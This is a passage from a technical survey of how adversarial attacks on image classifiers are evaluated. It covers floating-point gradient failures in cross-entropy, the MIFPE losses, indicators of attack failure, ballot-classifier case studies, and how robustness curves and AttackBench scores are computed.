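Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues made the test for unfinished runs precise. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, proposed six automatic checks for faulty attacks. The check for unfinished runs records the best loss found so far, L̂, at every iteration. It then compares the improvement over the last k of n iterations with the improvement over the whole run:

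D = |L̂(n) − L̂(n − k)| / (max L̂ − min L̂)

With k = 10, a run counts as unfinished if D is at least 1%. Suppose an attack lowers its loss from 5.0 to 1.0 in 100 iterations, and its best loss by iteration 90 was 1.2. Then D is 0.2/4.0, or 5%, and the run needs more iterations or larger steps.

This check works poorly when the step size shrinks to zero. Under the cosine schedule, the last 10 of 100 steps make up only about 0.2% of the total step length, so the loss will usually look settled at the end, even if a new run planned with more steps would have improved it.

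### Rounding errors in cross-entropy

Gradients often vanish because of rounding error. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits, so it can represent very small values but can't distinguish values near 1 that are less than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart.

In an untargeted attack, the cross-entropy gradient has the entry p_y − 1 for the true class and pᵢ for each wrong class i. If there are two classes and the true logit is larger by m, the program computes p_y as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Once m exceeds 16.6, e⁻ᵐ is below 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the sum rounds to exactly 1 and the true-class entry becomes 0. The wrong-class entry remains a small nonzero number because the program never adds it to 1.

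| Lead of true class | True-class entry, exact | True-class entry, 32-bit | Wrong-class entry, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | −4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 15 | −3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | −3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 17 | −4.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50 | −1.9 × 10⁻²² | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |
| 104 | −6.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0 | 0 |

The wrong-class entry becomes zero at a lead of between 103 and 104, where it falls below the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number. From a lead of about 87, it has fewer accurate digits, and some hardware and software replace numbers this small with zero.

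So between leads of about 17 and 103, the gradient is nonzero but points in the wrong direction. It keeps the terms that raise the wrong classes' scores but loses the one that lowers the true class's score. Rescaling the step or taking signs doesn't help, because that term is already lost by then.

This error can make an attack on the cat-and-dog classifier fail. With all the classifier's weights multiplied by 30, the logits are 90a + 30b for "cat" and 30a + 60b for "dog". At a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the cat leads by 21. The correct sign step lowers a and raises b, and with a step size of 0.1 the lead falls from 21 to 12, 3 and −6. In 32-bit arithmetic, the cat's entry is 0, so the cross-entropy gradient reflects only the dog logit, and each step raises both pixels. The lead grows to 24 after one step. After five steps, both pixels are white, the cat leads by 30, and the attack is stuck. As with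 the logit loss, the error would usually do less harm in a photograph.

Several fixes leave the cross-entropy formula unchanged. The program can compute the true-class entry as minus the sum of the other probabilities, which equals p_y − 1 in exact arithmetic and stays accurate for much larger leads. It can also compute the loss in 64-bit numbers, which keep the true-class entry nonzero up to a lead of about 37, whereas in 16-bit numbers it rounds to zero at about 7.6. A targeted attack doesn't have this problem at the start, because the entries for the current class and the target are then close to −1 and 1.

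### Zero gradients on ballots

Leads this large occur in ordinary classifiers. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a US ballot. The images are 40 by 50 pixels, and the two classes are "mark" and "non-mark". The classifiers had no defence against attacks, and they became extremely confident because the task is easy.

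The study ran PGD with cross-entropy on 500 marks and 500 non-marks and checked whether the gradient was exactly zero at the first step. For a ResNet-20 trained on clearly blank or filled bubbles, it was zero for all 1,000 images. For a small convolutional network trained on the same data, it was zero for all 500 marks but none of the non-marks. A linear classifier never produced a zero gradient on these bubbles.

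Mahmood and colleagues traced the cause by comparing two similar images of marks. In one, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, a lead of 97.8, and the gradient was zero. In the other, the lead was 36.6, the wrong class had a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the gradient was not zero. But by the arithmetic above, the second gradient had also lost its true-class entry. Counting exact zeros therefore misses many damaged gradients, probably including those for the 500 non-marks on the small network. The wrong class had an average probability of about 10⁻²¹ for those images, far too small to affect a sum near 1.

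With two classes, cross-entropy and the margin loss should produce the same images under Auto-PGD when the largest change to any pixel is limited. Large differences between them on these ballots therefore almost certainly have a numerical cause. On the small network, with a limit of 64/255, cross-entropy fooled the classifier on none of the 1,000 images, while the margin loss fooled it on 42%.

A random start may move an image out of the region where the gradient is zero, but Mahmood and colleagues point out that the gradient can still vanish at a later step. They instead used the margin loss, which is the numerator of DLR.

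### MIFPE and T-MIFPE

Another way to avoid the rounding error is to shrink the logits before computing cross-entropy. Yu and Xu proposed this in 2023 with a loss called MIFPE, for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors". As Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, the formula is

MIFPE(z, y) = cross-entropy(T · z / Δ, y), with T = 1

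where Δ is the gap between the two highest logits. The program treats Δ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. After the division, the highest logit always leads by exactly 1, so its probability can't round to 1.

For the logits (50, 30, 0), Δ is 20 and the scaled logits are (2.5, 1.5, 0). The gradient with respect to the original logits is (−0.0155, 0.0127, 0.0028), compared with about (−2 × 10⁻⁹, 2 × 10⁻⁹, 0) for plain cross-entropy. If the logits are scaled down to (5, 3, 0), the scaled logits stay the same and the gradient is ten times as large. Each pixel then changes the logits by only a tenth as much, so the two effects cancel. Like DLR, MIFPE therefore gives the same image gradient whatever the scale of the logits.

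The choice of T = 1 was empirical. The 2025 successor, T-MIFPE, replaces it with a value t* computed at each iteration. For an untargeted attack that hasn't succeeded yet, t* is the t that maximises

g(t) = (t/Δ)(1 − p_π₁)

where p_π₁ is the probability of the highest class after scaling. A larger g means a larger gradient, and so a smaller relative error if the rounding error itself stays the same size. Setting the derivative to zero gives

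t* = Δ · B(B − 1) / (−S)

B = Σ exp(t(zⱼ − z_π₁)/Δ)

S = Σ (zⱼ − z_π₁) exp(t(zⱼ − z_π₁)/Δ)

with both sums over all classes. B and S contain t themselves, so the program has to solve the equation numerically. Targeted attacks and attacks that have already succeeded need their own versions of g.

With two classes, t* is always about 1.28, and g is 3.5% larger there than at T = 1. For the logits (5, 3, 0), t* is about 1.12 and g is 0.7% larger. So there was little left to gain, which is consistent with the published results. Yu and colleagues ran PGD for 100 iterations with momentum and a cosine schedule. The table shows robust accuracy in percent, with AutoAttack's result from at least 4,900 iterations for comparison.

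| Defended network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation, CIFAR-10 | 63.18 | 60.51 | 60.60 | 60.10 | 60.09 | 60.04 |
| Early stopping, CIFAR-10 | 56.85 | 55.22 | 55.97 | 53.67 | 53.66 | 53.42 |
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 32.16 | 32.24 | 32.80 | 30.06 | 30.08 | 29.22 |

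On the 15 CIFAR-10 networks with an L∞ budget, robust accuracy was lower under T-MIFPE than under MIFPE by a median of 0.03 percentage points and at most 0.19. T-MIFPE was slightly worse than MIFPE on both ImageNet networks. On one MNIST network, cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 93.06%, compared with 93.08% for MIFPE and 93.07% for T-MIFPE, although Yu and colleagues say that both losses always beat cross-entropy.

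MIFPE beat cross-entropy on all 15 of those networks and the margin loss on 14, by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Rounding errors probably don't explain most of this advantage, because MIFPE also beat the margin loss, which uses no exponentials and so has no such errors to remove. Defended networks also tend to be much less confident than the ballot classifiers, so a lead of 17 would be unusual.

MIFPE also changes the gradient's direction, even in exact arithmetic. For logits (5, 3, 0), cross-entropy gives the third class 5% as much weight as the runner-up, and MIFPE gives it 22%. If the lead is below 1, the scaling makes the logits larger, so the attack concentrates more on the runner-up. The change in direction may well be MIFPE's main advantage on defended networks. Running plain cross-entropy in 64-bit numbers would be a good test, because it removes most of the rounding error without changing the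 class weights.

The neural level sets network is the most likely case of a numerical failure. Attacks using cross-entropy barely lowered its accuracy from the clean accuracy of 81.30%, while attacks using the margin loss or MIFPE lowered it to about 40%.

The theory behind t* also makes the doubtful assumption that rounding error has a fixed upper limit, about 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit numbers, however small the gradient is. This is reasonable for the gradient's true-class entry, which comes from subtracting 1 from a number near 1. But the other entries keep about seven accurate digits until they approach the smallest 32-bit numbers, so their rounding error shrinks as they do.

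### What "diverging gradients" can mean

A paper that says it excluded runs because the "gradients diverged" could mean three different things, and they call for different responses.

The steps may be too large. Suppose an attack minimises squared distance plus a loss, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does, but uses plain gradient descent. Once the image has the target label by the required lead, the loss term is zero and only the squared distance has a gradient, 2δ. A step with multiplier α then changes the perturbation from δ to

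(1 − 2α)δ

With a step size of α = 0.1, the perturbation shrinks by a fifth per step. With α = 0.9, it changes sign at each step but still shrinks. With α = 1.1, it grows by 20% per step until clipping stops it. The gradient is correct in all three cases, so the researcher can fix the diverging run by repeating it with a smaller step size. The failure counts against the loss only if the attack still fails at every step size in a range that the researcher fixed beforehand. Steps that use only the gradient's sign have a constant length, so they can't grow like this, but they can jump back and forth across a solution.

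The loss formula may also make the gradient grow without limit. MIFPE divides by the gap between the top two logits, which approaches zero at the decision boundary. With two classes and a gap of 0.001, each entry of its gradient is about 269 in size, compared with 1 for the margin loss. An attack that uses raw gradients would jump far away just as it reached the boundary. Rescaling each step to a fixed length prevents the jump, and the researcher should then rescale the steps for every loss. If the top two logits are equal, the program divides by zero, so it needs a small constant in the denominator.

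DLR has a similar weakness when the highest and third-highest logits are close together. Pintor and colleagues found this on a defence called Deep Neural Rejection, which gives nearly equal scores to images unlike its training data. The defence's robust accuracy against Auto-PGD was 20% with DLR and 2% with cross-entropy, which they attribute to DLR's extremely small denominator. Auto-PGD already adjusts its step size, so a smaller step is unlikely to help, and this failure is evidence against using DLR on that classifier.

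Infinite or undefined values usually come from the program. The exponential of any number above about 88.7 is too large for a 32-bit number, so a careless softmax can end up dividing infinity by infinity. If a program first computes a probability of 0 and then takes its logarithm, the loss is infinite. The standard remedy is to compute the log-probability directly:

log p_y = z_y − z_max − log Σ exp(zᵢ − z_max)

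If the program subtracts the largest logit from every logit before computing cross-entropy, no exponent is above zero and the sum of the exponentials is at least 1. A failure that disappears with this change isn't evidence against cross-entropy, because the two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic. The researcher should fix the program and rerun the attack.

Undefined values (NaNs) can also produce false successes. If one enters the image, it usually spreads to all the logits, and common programs then pick the first class as the highest. The attack therefore appears to succeed on any image whose true class is different. Checking that every pixel lies between 0 and 1 catches the error, provided undefined values fail the check.

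### Six indicators and what the fixes changed

Faulty code can also lose successful attacks. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD programs then in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image of a run, even if the model classified it correctly and had misclassified an earlier one. A wrapper like the one in AttackBench fixes this.

Their six indicators cover this error and five others.

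| Indicator | Condition | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero or its calculation returns an error | Replace the derivative of the faulty component with a simple approximation |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over many random changes |
| Silent success | The run contains an adversarial image but ends on one that isn't | Return the best image |
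| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss improved by at least 1% of its range in the last 10 iterations | Use more iterations or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute model but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a distance budget | Change the loss |

For unstable predictions, the check draws 100 random points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 from the image and calculates

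V = min(average of |(L₀ − Lᵢ)/L₀|, 1)

where L₀ is the loss at the image and Lᵢ the loss at each random point. A high value means that the gradient at one point says little about the loss nearby.

Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven published defences and repaired the attacks on them. The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, on 100 images. The Auto-PGD columns give its results without repairs.

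| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack | Main repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 | Logits instead of softmax |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 | Averaged loss, best image, more iterations |
| Input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 | Averaged loss, best image, more iterations |
| Ensemble diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 iterations instead of 10 |
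| Turning a weakness into a strength | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 | Rescaled gradient, 100 iterations instead of 50 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 | Approximate derivative of the compression |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 | More iterations, a loss that avoids the rejection class |

Cross-entropy was the stronger loss under Auto-PGD on three defences and DLR on two, with two ties. On defensive distillation the gap was 99 points in favour of DLR, and on "turning a weakness into a strength", which rejects suspicious images, it was 65 points in favour of cross-entropy. An average over such defences would mostly reflect which of them the researcher had included. (For JPEG compression, the original attack and Auto-PGD both targeted the model without the compression, so those figures measure transfer.)

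Most of the repairs combined several changes, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. For k-winners-take-all, though, silent success affected 23% of images in the original attack, so returning the best image would have lowered robust accuracy from 67% to about 44% with no extra iterations.

The researchers chose these defences because earlier work had found their evaluations faulty, or because the defences included a detector. The results show that the indicators respond to known faults, but not how common such faults are. No indicator responded in two control runs known to be sound, one on an undefended network and one on an adversarially trained network.

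### Removing the distance budget

An attack with an unlimited distance budget should bring robust accuracy to zero, because it can turn any image into a picture of a different class. If it doesn't, the attack has failed, regardless of the classifier. Under L∞ with pixels between 0 and 1, a budget of 1 is enough for this test. True robust accuracy also can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows everything that a smaller one does, so a measured rise is another sign of a failed attack.

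Cross-entropy failed both checks on the ballots. Mahmood and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on 12 classifiers, made by training six kinds of classifier separately on two sets of images. One set contained only blank and filled bubbles, and the other added artificial marks close to the border between the classes. At a budget of 255/255, cross-entropy left robust accuracy above zero on 5 of the 12 classifiers, while the margin loss reduced it to zero on all of them. The following results, again in percent, show the pattern for four of the classifiers.

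| Classifier | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Margin | 100 | 99.5 | 50.0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, added marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| | Margin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16, added marks | Cross-entropy | 100 | 49.2 | 0 | 45.3 |
| | Margin | 100 | 49.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Twins transformer, added marks | Cross-entropy | 24.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
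| | Margin | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the VGG-16, robust accuracy under cross-entropy rose from 0% to 45.3% when the budget grew from 64/255 to 255/255. One possible reason is that Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the budget. At the largest budget, its first step can turn every pixel black or white, and the classifier may be so confident about the resulting image that the gradient vanishes.

A loss can pass the check and still do poorly at a smaller budget, because with a large enough budget even a poor direction can eventually lead to a mistake. On the Twins transformer, cross-entropy passed the check but failed on almost a quarter of the images at 4/255. The margin loss succeeded on nearly all of those images.

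A follow-up study by Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, used the check to choose its settings. They started each attack at its largest budget. If robust accuracy wasn't zero, they changed the number of iterations, the step size or the random start until it was, and then kept those settings for all smaller budgets. With cross-entropy, "extensive tuning" still left robust accuracy at 1.7% (17 of 1,000 images) on one transformer, though it fell to zero on the other five models they list. With the margin loss, it fell to zero on all eight models.

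This failure is much smaller than the one in 2025, when cross-entropy didn't fool a ResNet-20 on any image. The new study used different training images and tuned the attack more thoroughly. It also trained its ResNet-20 models with weight decay, which keeps weights small and probably limits the size of the logits. So cross-entropy fails on models with very large logits, but the 2025 result doesn't show that it fails on ballots or ResNets in general.

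Kamal and colleagues also ran attacks that could change only 20 of the 2,000 pixels. Most models kept robust accuracies of 50% to 100% even with no limit on the size of each change. These attacks didn't fail the check, which applies only when every limit is removed and the attacker can produce any image. The check can't replace tuning at the budget of interest, because settings that work at the largest budget may be poor at smaller ones.

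A failed check doesn't show how wrong the result at the normal budget is. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD without a budget on ten images for each of six published robust models. With both cross-entropy and DLR, it failed on at least two images for every model, and they concluded that all these evaluations were unreliable. For Carmon and colleagues' model, the check failed on three or four images, and robust accuracy at 8/255 was 55% to 59% on 100 images. AutoAttack's figure on the full test set, which Yu and colleagues list, is 59.53%, so the evaluation had not missed a large weakness despite the failed check. For a model trained with the MMA method, the check failed on only two images, and robust accuracy was 47% to 49%, but AutoAttack's figure for an MMA-trained network is 39.76%. In this small sample, the number of failures didn't predict the size of the error.

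### How dropped runs change the ranking

Leaving out runs that diverged or had no gradient raises the success rate of the loss that has the most such runs. Omitting them may seem natural because they look like technical accidents.

| | Loss A | Loss B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 60 | 70 |
| Failed with valid values | 20 | 30 |
| Stopped with undefined values | 20 | 0 |
| Success rate without the stopped runs | 75% | 70% |
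| Success rate over all images | 60% | 70% |

If an attack succeeds on a share s of all images and the researcher drops a share d as failed runs, the reported success rate is s/(1 − d). Dropping 20% of the images raises the reported rate to 1.25 times the true rate.

The ballots are a more extreme case. The small convolutional network trained on bubbles had a zero gradient on all 500 marks, and cross-entropy left it with a robust accuracy of 50% at the largest budget. The images it still classified correctly were presumably the marks. Dropping them would raise the attack's reported success rate from 50% to 100%.

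Reruns can be just as unfair if only one loss gets them. If 12 of loss A's 20 stopped runs succeed with a smaller step, A has 72 successes and overtakes B. But perhaps four of B's 30 failures would also succeed with a smaller step, which would put B ahead again at 74. The rule has to exist before the results do:

1. Every image on the test list stays in the denominator for every loss.
2. Every failed run gets the same number of reruns with the same changes, such as half the step size and then twice the cap, whatever the loss and the cause of the failure.
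3. The passes used in reruns count towards the cost of the attack.
4. After fixing a program error, the researcher reruns all images that it could have affected, including those on which the attack had succeeded.
5. The paper reports success before and after the reruns, with a separate count for each cause of failure.

Averages of distance or iterations also need a value or a bound for the runs that still fail.

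Some repairs fix only the arithmetic, while others change the loss. Computing cross-entropy in 64-bit numbers or with the direct formula for log p_y would leave the gradient unchanged in exact arithmetic, so the result still counts as a result for cross-entropy. Dividing the logits by their gap changes the gradient, so the result counts as one for MIFPE. In a study of existing attack programs, a vanished gradient can fairly count against cross-entropy, because anyone who runs those programs will get the same failure. If the aim is to find which loss gives the better direction, researchers should first repair the arithmetic and count only the failures that remain.

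## Comparing attacks over all perturbation sizes

The attack with the highest success rate at one distance budget may not have the highest at another. Researchers can avoid picking a budget by using a robustness curve to compare attacks at all of them.

### From distances to a curve

The curve needs one number per image: the smallest distance d(x) at which the attack fooled the classifier. An image that was misclassified from the start has a distance of 0, and an image on which the attack failed has an infinite distance. Robust accuracy at budget ε is then

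ρ(ε) = (number of images with d(x) > ε) / (number of images)

The curve starts at clean accuracy and steps down at each recorded distance. A stronger attack has a lower curve. The median distance is the budget at which the curve reaches 50%.

Suppose attacks A and B run on four images, all correctly classified at first.

| Image | A: distance | B: distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
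| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | none found | 4 |

Their curves cross between budgets of 1 and 2.

| Budget | Robust accuracy under A | Robust accuracy under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 0% |

A paper with a budget of 1 would recommend A, and one with a budget of 2 would recommend B.

A minimum-norm attack gives these distances directly. A fixed-budget attack does not minimize the perturbation size within its budget, so the researcher has to run it at many budgets or search for the smallest successful budget on each image.

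### Curves that cross

In *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) plotted success rate against L2 distance for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10. Adding momentum to the basic iterative method made it stronger at smaller distances, but the two curves crossed at a success rate near 100%, and the version without momentum was stronger at larger distances.

The ranking of two losses can likewise change as the perturbation budget grows. On Mahmood and colleagues' VGG-16 ballot classifier, cross-entropy was ahead of the margin loss by three images at a budget of 16/255 but far behind it at 255/255.

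Wu and colleagues proposed settling such cases by comparing the areas under the attacks' success curves. The researcher chooses a range of distances, divides it into equal parts, and runs each attack with many settings. In each part, only the attack's best result counts, because a real attacker would choose the best settings for that distance. The researcher then joins these points with straight lines or fits a polynomial to them, and measures the area under the resulting curve.

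Taking the best result is reasonable if every attack gets the same number of settings, because an attack tried with fifty settings has more chances of a lucky result than one tried with five. The polynomial is harder to justify. Wu and colleagues found that polynomials of degree below five could produce success rates above 100% or below 0%, and they call the choice of degree an unsolved problem. A researcher who stores a distance for each image doesn't need to choose a degree, because the curve is then known exactly.

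### The area is a mean distance

The area under a robustness curve up to a limit ε₀ has a simple meaning. A single image counts as correctly classified at every budget below its distance d, and as fooled from d onwards. It therefore contributes a strip of height 1 and length d, or length ε₀ if d is larger. The curve is the average of these strips, so

area up to ε₀ = average of min(d(x), ε₀)

A failed attack therefore contributes ε₀ to the mean, the same as a success at a distance of ε₀ or more. This is the restricted mean used earlier for unfinished runs, with distance in place of iterations.

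The limit can decide the winner. For A and B, the areas are as follows, and a smaller area means a stronger attack.

| Upper limit | Area for A | Area for B | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.00 | A |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | Tie |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.50 | Tie |
| 6 | 3.00 | 2.50 | B |

Comparing attacks by area means choosing a range of perturbation sizes instead of a single budget. If one attack's curve is never above the other's, the choice of range cannot reverse their ranking. If the curves cross, a study should report where they cross as well as the areas.

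The area is an average over images, so when a researcher tests two losses on the same images, the standard error of the difference between their areas is easy to calculate. The researcher first subtracts one loss's capped distance from the other's for each image. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of images.

### How AttackBench computes its score

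The optimality score in AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, compares an attack's area with the best area that the tested attacks achieve together. The procedure has six steps:

1. Put the classifier in the wrapper described earlier, which limits each attack to 2,000 passes per image and keeps the best adversarial image.
2. Run every attack on the same images. A hash, which is a fingerprint computed from the pixel values, identifies each image even if the order changes.
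3. For each image, take the smallest distance that any attack found. Together, these distances define the "empirical best attack".
4. Set ε₀ to the largest of them, which is where the empirical best attack's curve reaches zero.
5. Compute the attack's local optimality on this classifier.
6. Average the local optimality over all classifiers to get the global optimality, and rank the attacks by it.

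The formula for local optimality is

local optimality = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area of the attack) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area of the empirical best)

where ρ(0) is clean accuracy. (The preprint and the published version both print ρ(ε₀) here, although the text around the formula describes clean accuracy. Scionis and colleagues write ρ(0) in their version of the formula.) An attack that finds nothing has an area of ρ(0) · ε₀ and scores 0. An attack that matches the empirical best on every image scores 1.

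If A and B are the only attacks in the pool, the smallest distances for the four images are 1, 2, 2 and 4. The limit ε₀ is therefore 4, and the empirical best has an area of 2.25. Both attacks have an area of 2.5, so each scores

(4 − 2.5) / (4 − 2.25) = 0.857

The scores are equal although A succeeds on 75% of the images and B on all of them. B's success on image 4 adds nothing to its score because the distance there equals the limit. A's better result on image 1 offsets its worse result on image 3.

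The hardest image sets the limit, so adding one image can change how much every failure counts. Suppose the test set gains a fifth image that both attacks fool at a distance of 10. A's failure on image 4 now counts as 10 instead of 4. A's score falls to 0.77 and B's rises to 0.97, although the attacks did equally well on the new image.

Adding a stronger attack can also change how the others rank. In the four-image example, suppose a third attack fools image 4 at a distance of 2 and does no better than A or B on the other images. The limit drops to 2, so A gets a perfect score of 1 despite failing on image 4, and B scores 0, even though neither attack's results have changed. Such extreme swings are unlikely with thousands of images, but every score still depends on which other attacks are in the pool.

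The same weakness can also produce very different scores on different classifiers. Suppose an attack always finds distances twice the smallest known ones. If the smallest known distance is 0.1ε₀ for nearly all images, the attack scores about (1 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.1), or 89%. If it is 0.4ε₀, the attack scores about (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.4), or 33%. An optimality of 90% therefore does not mean that perturbations are 10% too large.

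### What the averages hide

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of published attacks, all untargeted and nearly all with default settings. They attacked five classifiers on the full CIFAR-10 test set and four on 5,000 ImageNet images. σ-zero, a minimum-norm attack, led under L0 on both datasets, and DDN led under L2. Versions of Auto-PGD and PDPGD were near the top under L1 and L∞. No attack reached a global optimality of 100%, so every attack missed some smaller perturbations that others found.

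The preprint gives a total of 815 experiments, but its counts for the two datasets, 510 and 140, add up to 650. The abstract of the published version still refers to "over 800 different configurations". The discrepancy doesn't affect any individual score, but it leaves the size of the benchmark unclear.

An attack's results on individual classifiers can differ greatly from its average. The next table gives local optimality under L2 on CIFAR-10, in percent, for three attacks. FAB is a minimum-norm attack from Croce and Hein.

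| Classifier | DDN (Foolbox) | Auto-PGD (original program) | FAB (AdvLib) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0 | 97.9 | 96.9 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 | 81.1 | 86.1 |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 97.9 | 96.6 | 97.4 |
| k-winners-take-all | 83.2 | 92.8 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 96.6 | 96.0 | 95.6 |
| Average | 92.9 | 92.9 | 75.4 |

DDN and Auto-PGD tie on average, but DDN leads by 7.6 points on the certified defence and trails by 9.6 on k-winners-take-all, a defence that obscures gradients. FAB's average of 75.4% is not close to any of its five results. Without k-winners-take-all, FAB would average 94.0%, ahead of Auto-PGD. FAB's problem with k-winners-take-all does not show up in its success rate, because it eventually fooled that classifier on 98.2% of images, but only at very large distances.

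The attack that looks best therefore depends on how many classifiers of each kind are in the set. Anyone planning to test ordinary adversarially trained networks should use the rows for those networks instead of the average.

### Programs that share a name

Implementations of the same attack often differed more from each other than the best attacks did. These results are for the adversarially trained network in the last row above, again under L2.

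| Attack | Best program | Local optimality | Worst program | Local optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Torchattacks | 94.9% | AdvLib | 29.4% |
| Basic iterative method | Foolbox | 95.3% | ART | 23.8% |
| FMN | AdvLib | 96.4% | Foolbox | 48.0% |
| Auto-PGD | Original | 96.0% | ART | 54.3% |

Every program in the table succeeded on at least 99% of images, so the gaps come almost entirely from the distances. No library is a safe choice for every attack. For example, AdvLib has one of the best versions of FMN but the worst version of PGD.

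Some of these gaps come from default settings, such as the restarts in ART's version of Auto-PGD. When a benchmark runs attacks with their defaults, the scores depend partly on how well those defaults suit the benchmark's conditions. These scores are useful to someone who will run the code unchanged, but a low score doesn't show that the underlying method is weak. Two losses from different libraries could differ by 50 points for reasons unrelated to the losses.

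Cinà and colleagues also found code that crashed. The original program for the Brendel-Bethge attack stopped if any image was still correctly classified after the initial step. Torchattacks' DeepFool failed when an image's label equalled the number of classes, and Foolbox's L0 version of FMN went out of bounds while projecting the image.

The benchmark's tables also contain an anomaly. On the adversarially trained network under L∞, Torchattacks' Auto-PGD used one forward pass per image and no backward pass, so it never computed a gradient. Its successes, 7.6% of images, must be images that the classifier already got wrong. By the formula, its optimality should be 0, but the table gives 63.2%. The fast gradient sign method has a lower optimality, 60.3%, despite a success rate of 91.7%.

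The same Auto-PGD program was among the best when it attacked one image at a time, so the problem probably came from how it worked with the wrapper on batches. The scores of attacks that fail on most images are therefore unreliable. The leading attacks succeed on nearly every image, so an error in how the benchmark scores failures would barely change their scores.

### Did the loss cause the ImageNet gap?

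Cinà and colleagues found a large gap between two implementations of Auto-PGD on ImageNet. Under L2, AdvLib's implementation, which uses DLR by default, scored 95.9%, while the original, which used cross-entropy, scored 36.2%. Under L∞, the scores were 97% and 39.1%. If the loss were the cause, DLR would have a large advantage over cross-entropy.

The CIFAR-10 results make this doubtful. When each program used its default loss, the cross-entropy version had higher local optimality in seven of ten comparisons.

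| Classifier | L2: original | L2: AdvLib | L∞: original | L∞: AdvLib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97.9 | 96.8 | 99.0 | 97.9 |
| Certified defence | 81.1 | 70.6 | 97.8 | 90.8 |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 96.6 | 94.9 | 99.0 | 97.6 |
| k-winners-take-all | 92.8 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 95.8 |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 96.0 | 95.7 | 98.4 | 98.7 |

In Yu and colleagues' tests on a defended ImageNet ResNet-50, cross-entropy was slightly stronger than DLR, even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. More classes could weaken cross-entropy because this loss blends the wrong classes together.

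The preprint is also inconsistent about the gap. Its table of leading attacks groups the two programs together for ImageNet under L2, and the caption describes grouped programs as giving similar results, but their scores are 36.2% and 95.9%.

A fault or setting that affected only the ImageNet runs would explain these results at least as well as the change of loss. Running each program with both cross-entropy and DLR, four runs in all, would show whether the difference in score comes from the loss or from something else in the code.

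### Building an ensemble from the best distances

No attack finds the smallest distance on every image, so the strongest estimate comes from running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance found for each image. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis et al., July 2026) studies which attacks to include when the number of passes is limited. It uses 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 10 ImageNet classifiers, with 1,000 images for each.

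Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, some of which work only under certain norms. One is APGDmin, their adaptation of Auto-PGD, which adjusts the distance budget during the run. It has a cross-entropy version and a DLR version. Each attack can also target any of the nine most likely wrong classes, and most can restart from up to five random points. Each run is limited to 1,000 passes.

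A greedy algorithm builds the ensemble. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly makes the change with the highest value of

(increase in average optimality) / (added passes)

A change can add a new run or extend one already chosen. Scionis and colleagues used the algorithm to choose ensembles on 17 of the classifiers, then tested them on the other 13. Average optimality always differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the two groups, so the ensembles worked about as well on new classifiers.

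The next table gives the results on the 13 test classifiers. The last two columns show the number of classifiers on which the 12,000-pass ensemble equalled or beat AutoAttack.

| Norm | Optimality, 4,000 passes | Optimality, 12,000 passes | By area | At the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.83% | 98.94% | 13 | 10 |
| L2 | 98.83% | 99.56% | 12 | 13 |
| L∞ | 99.29% | 99.57% | 10 | 5 |

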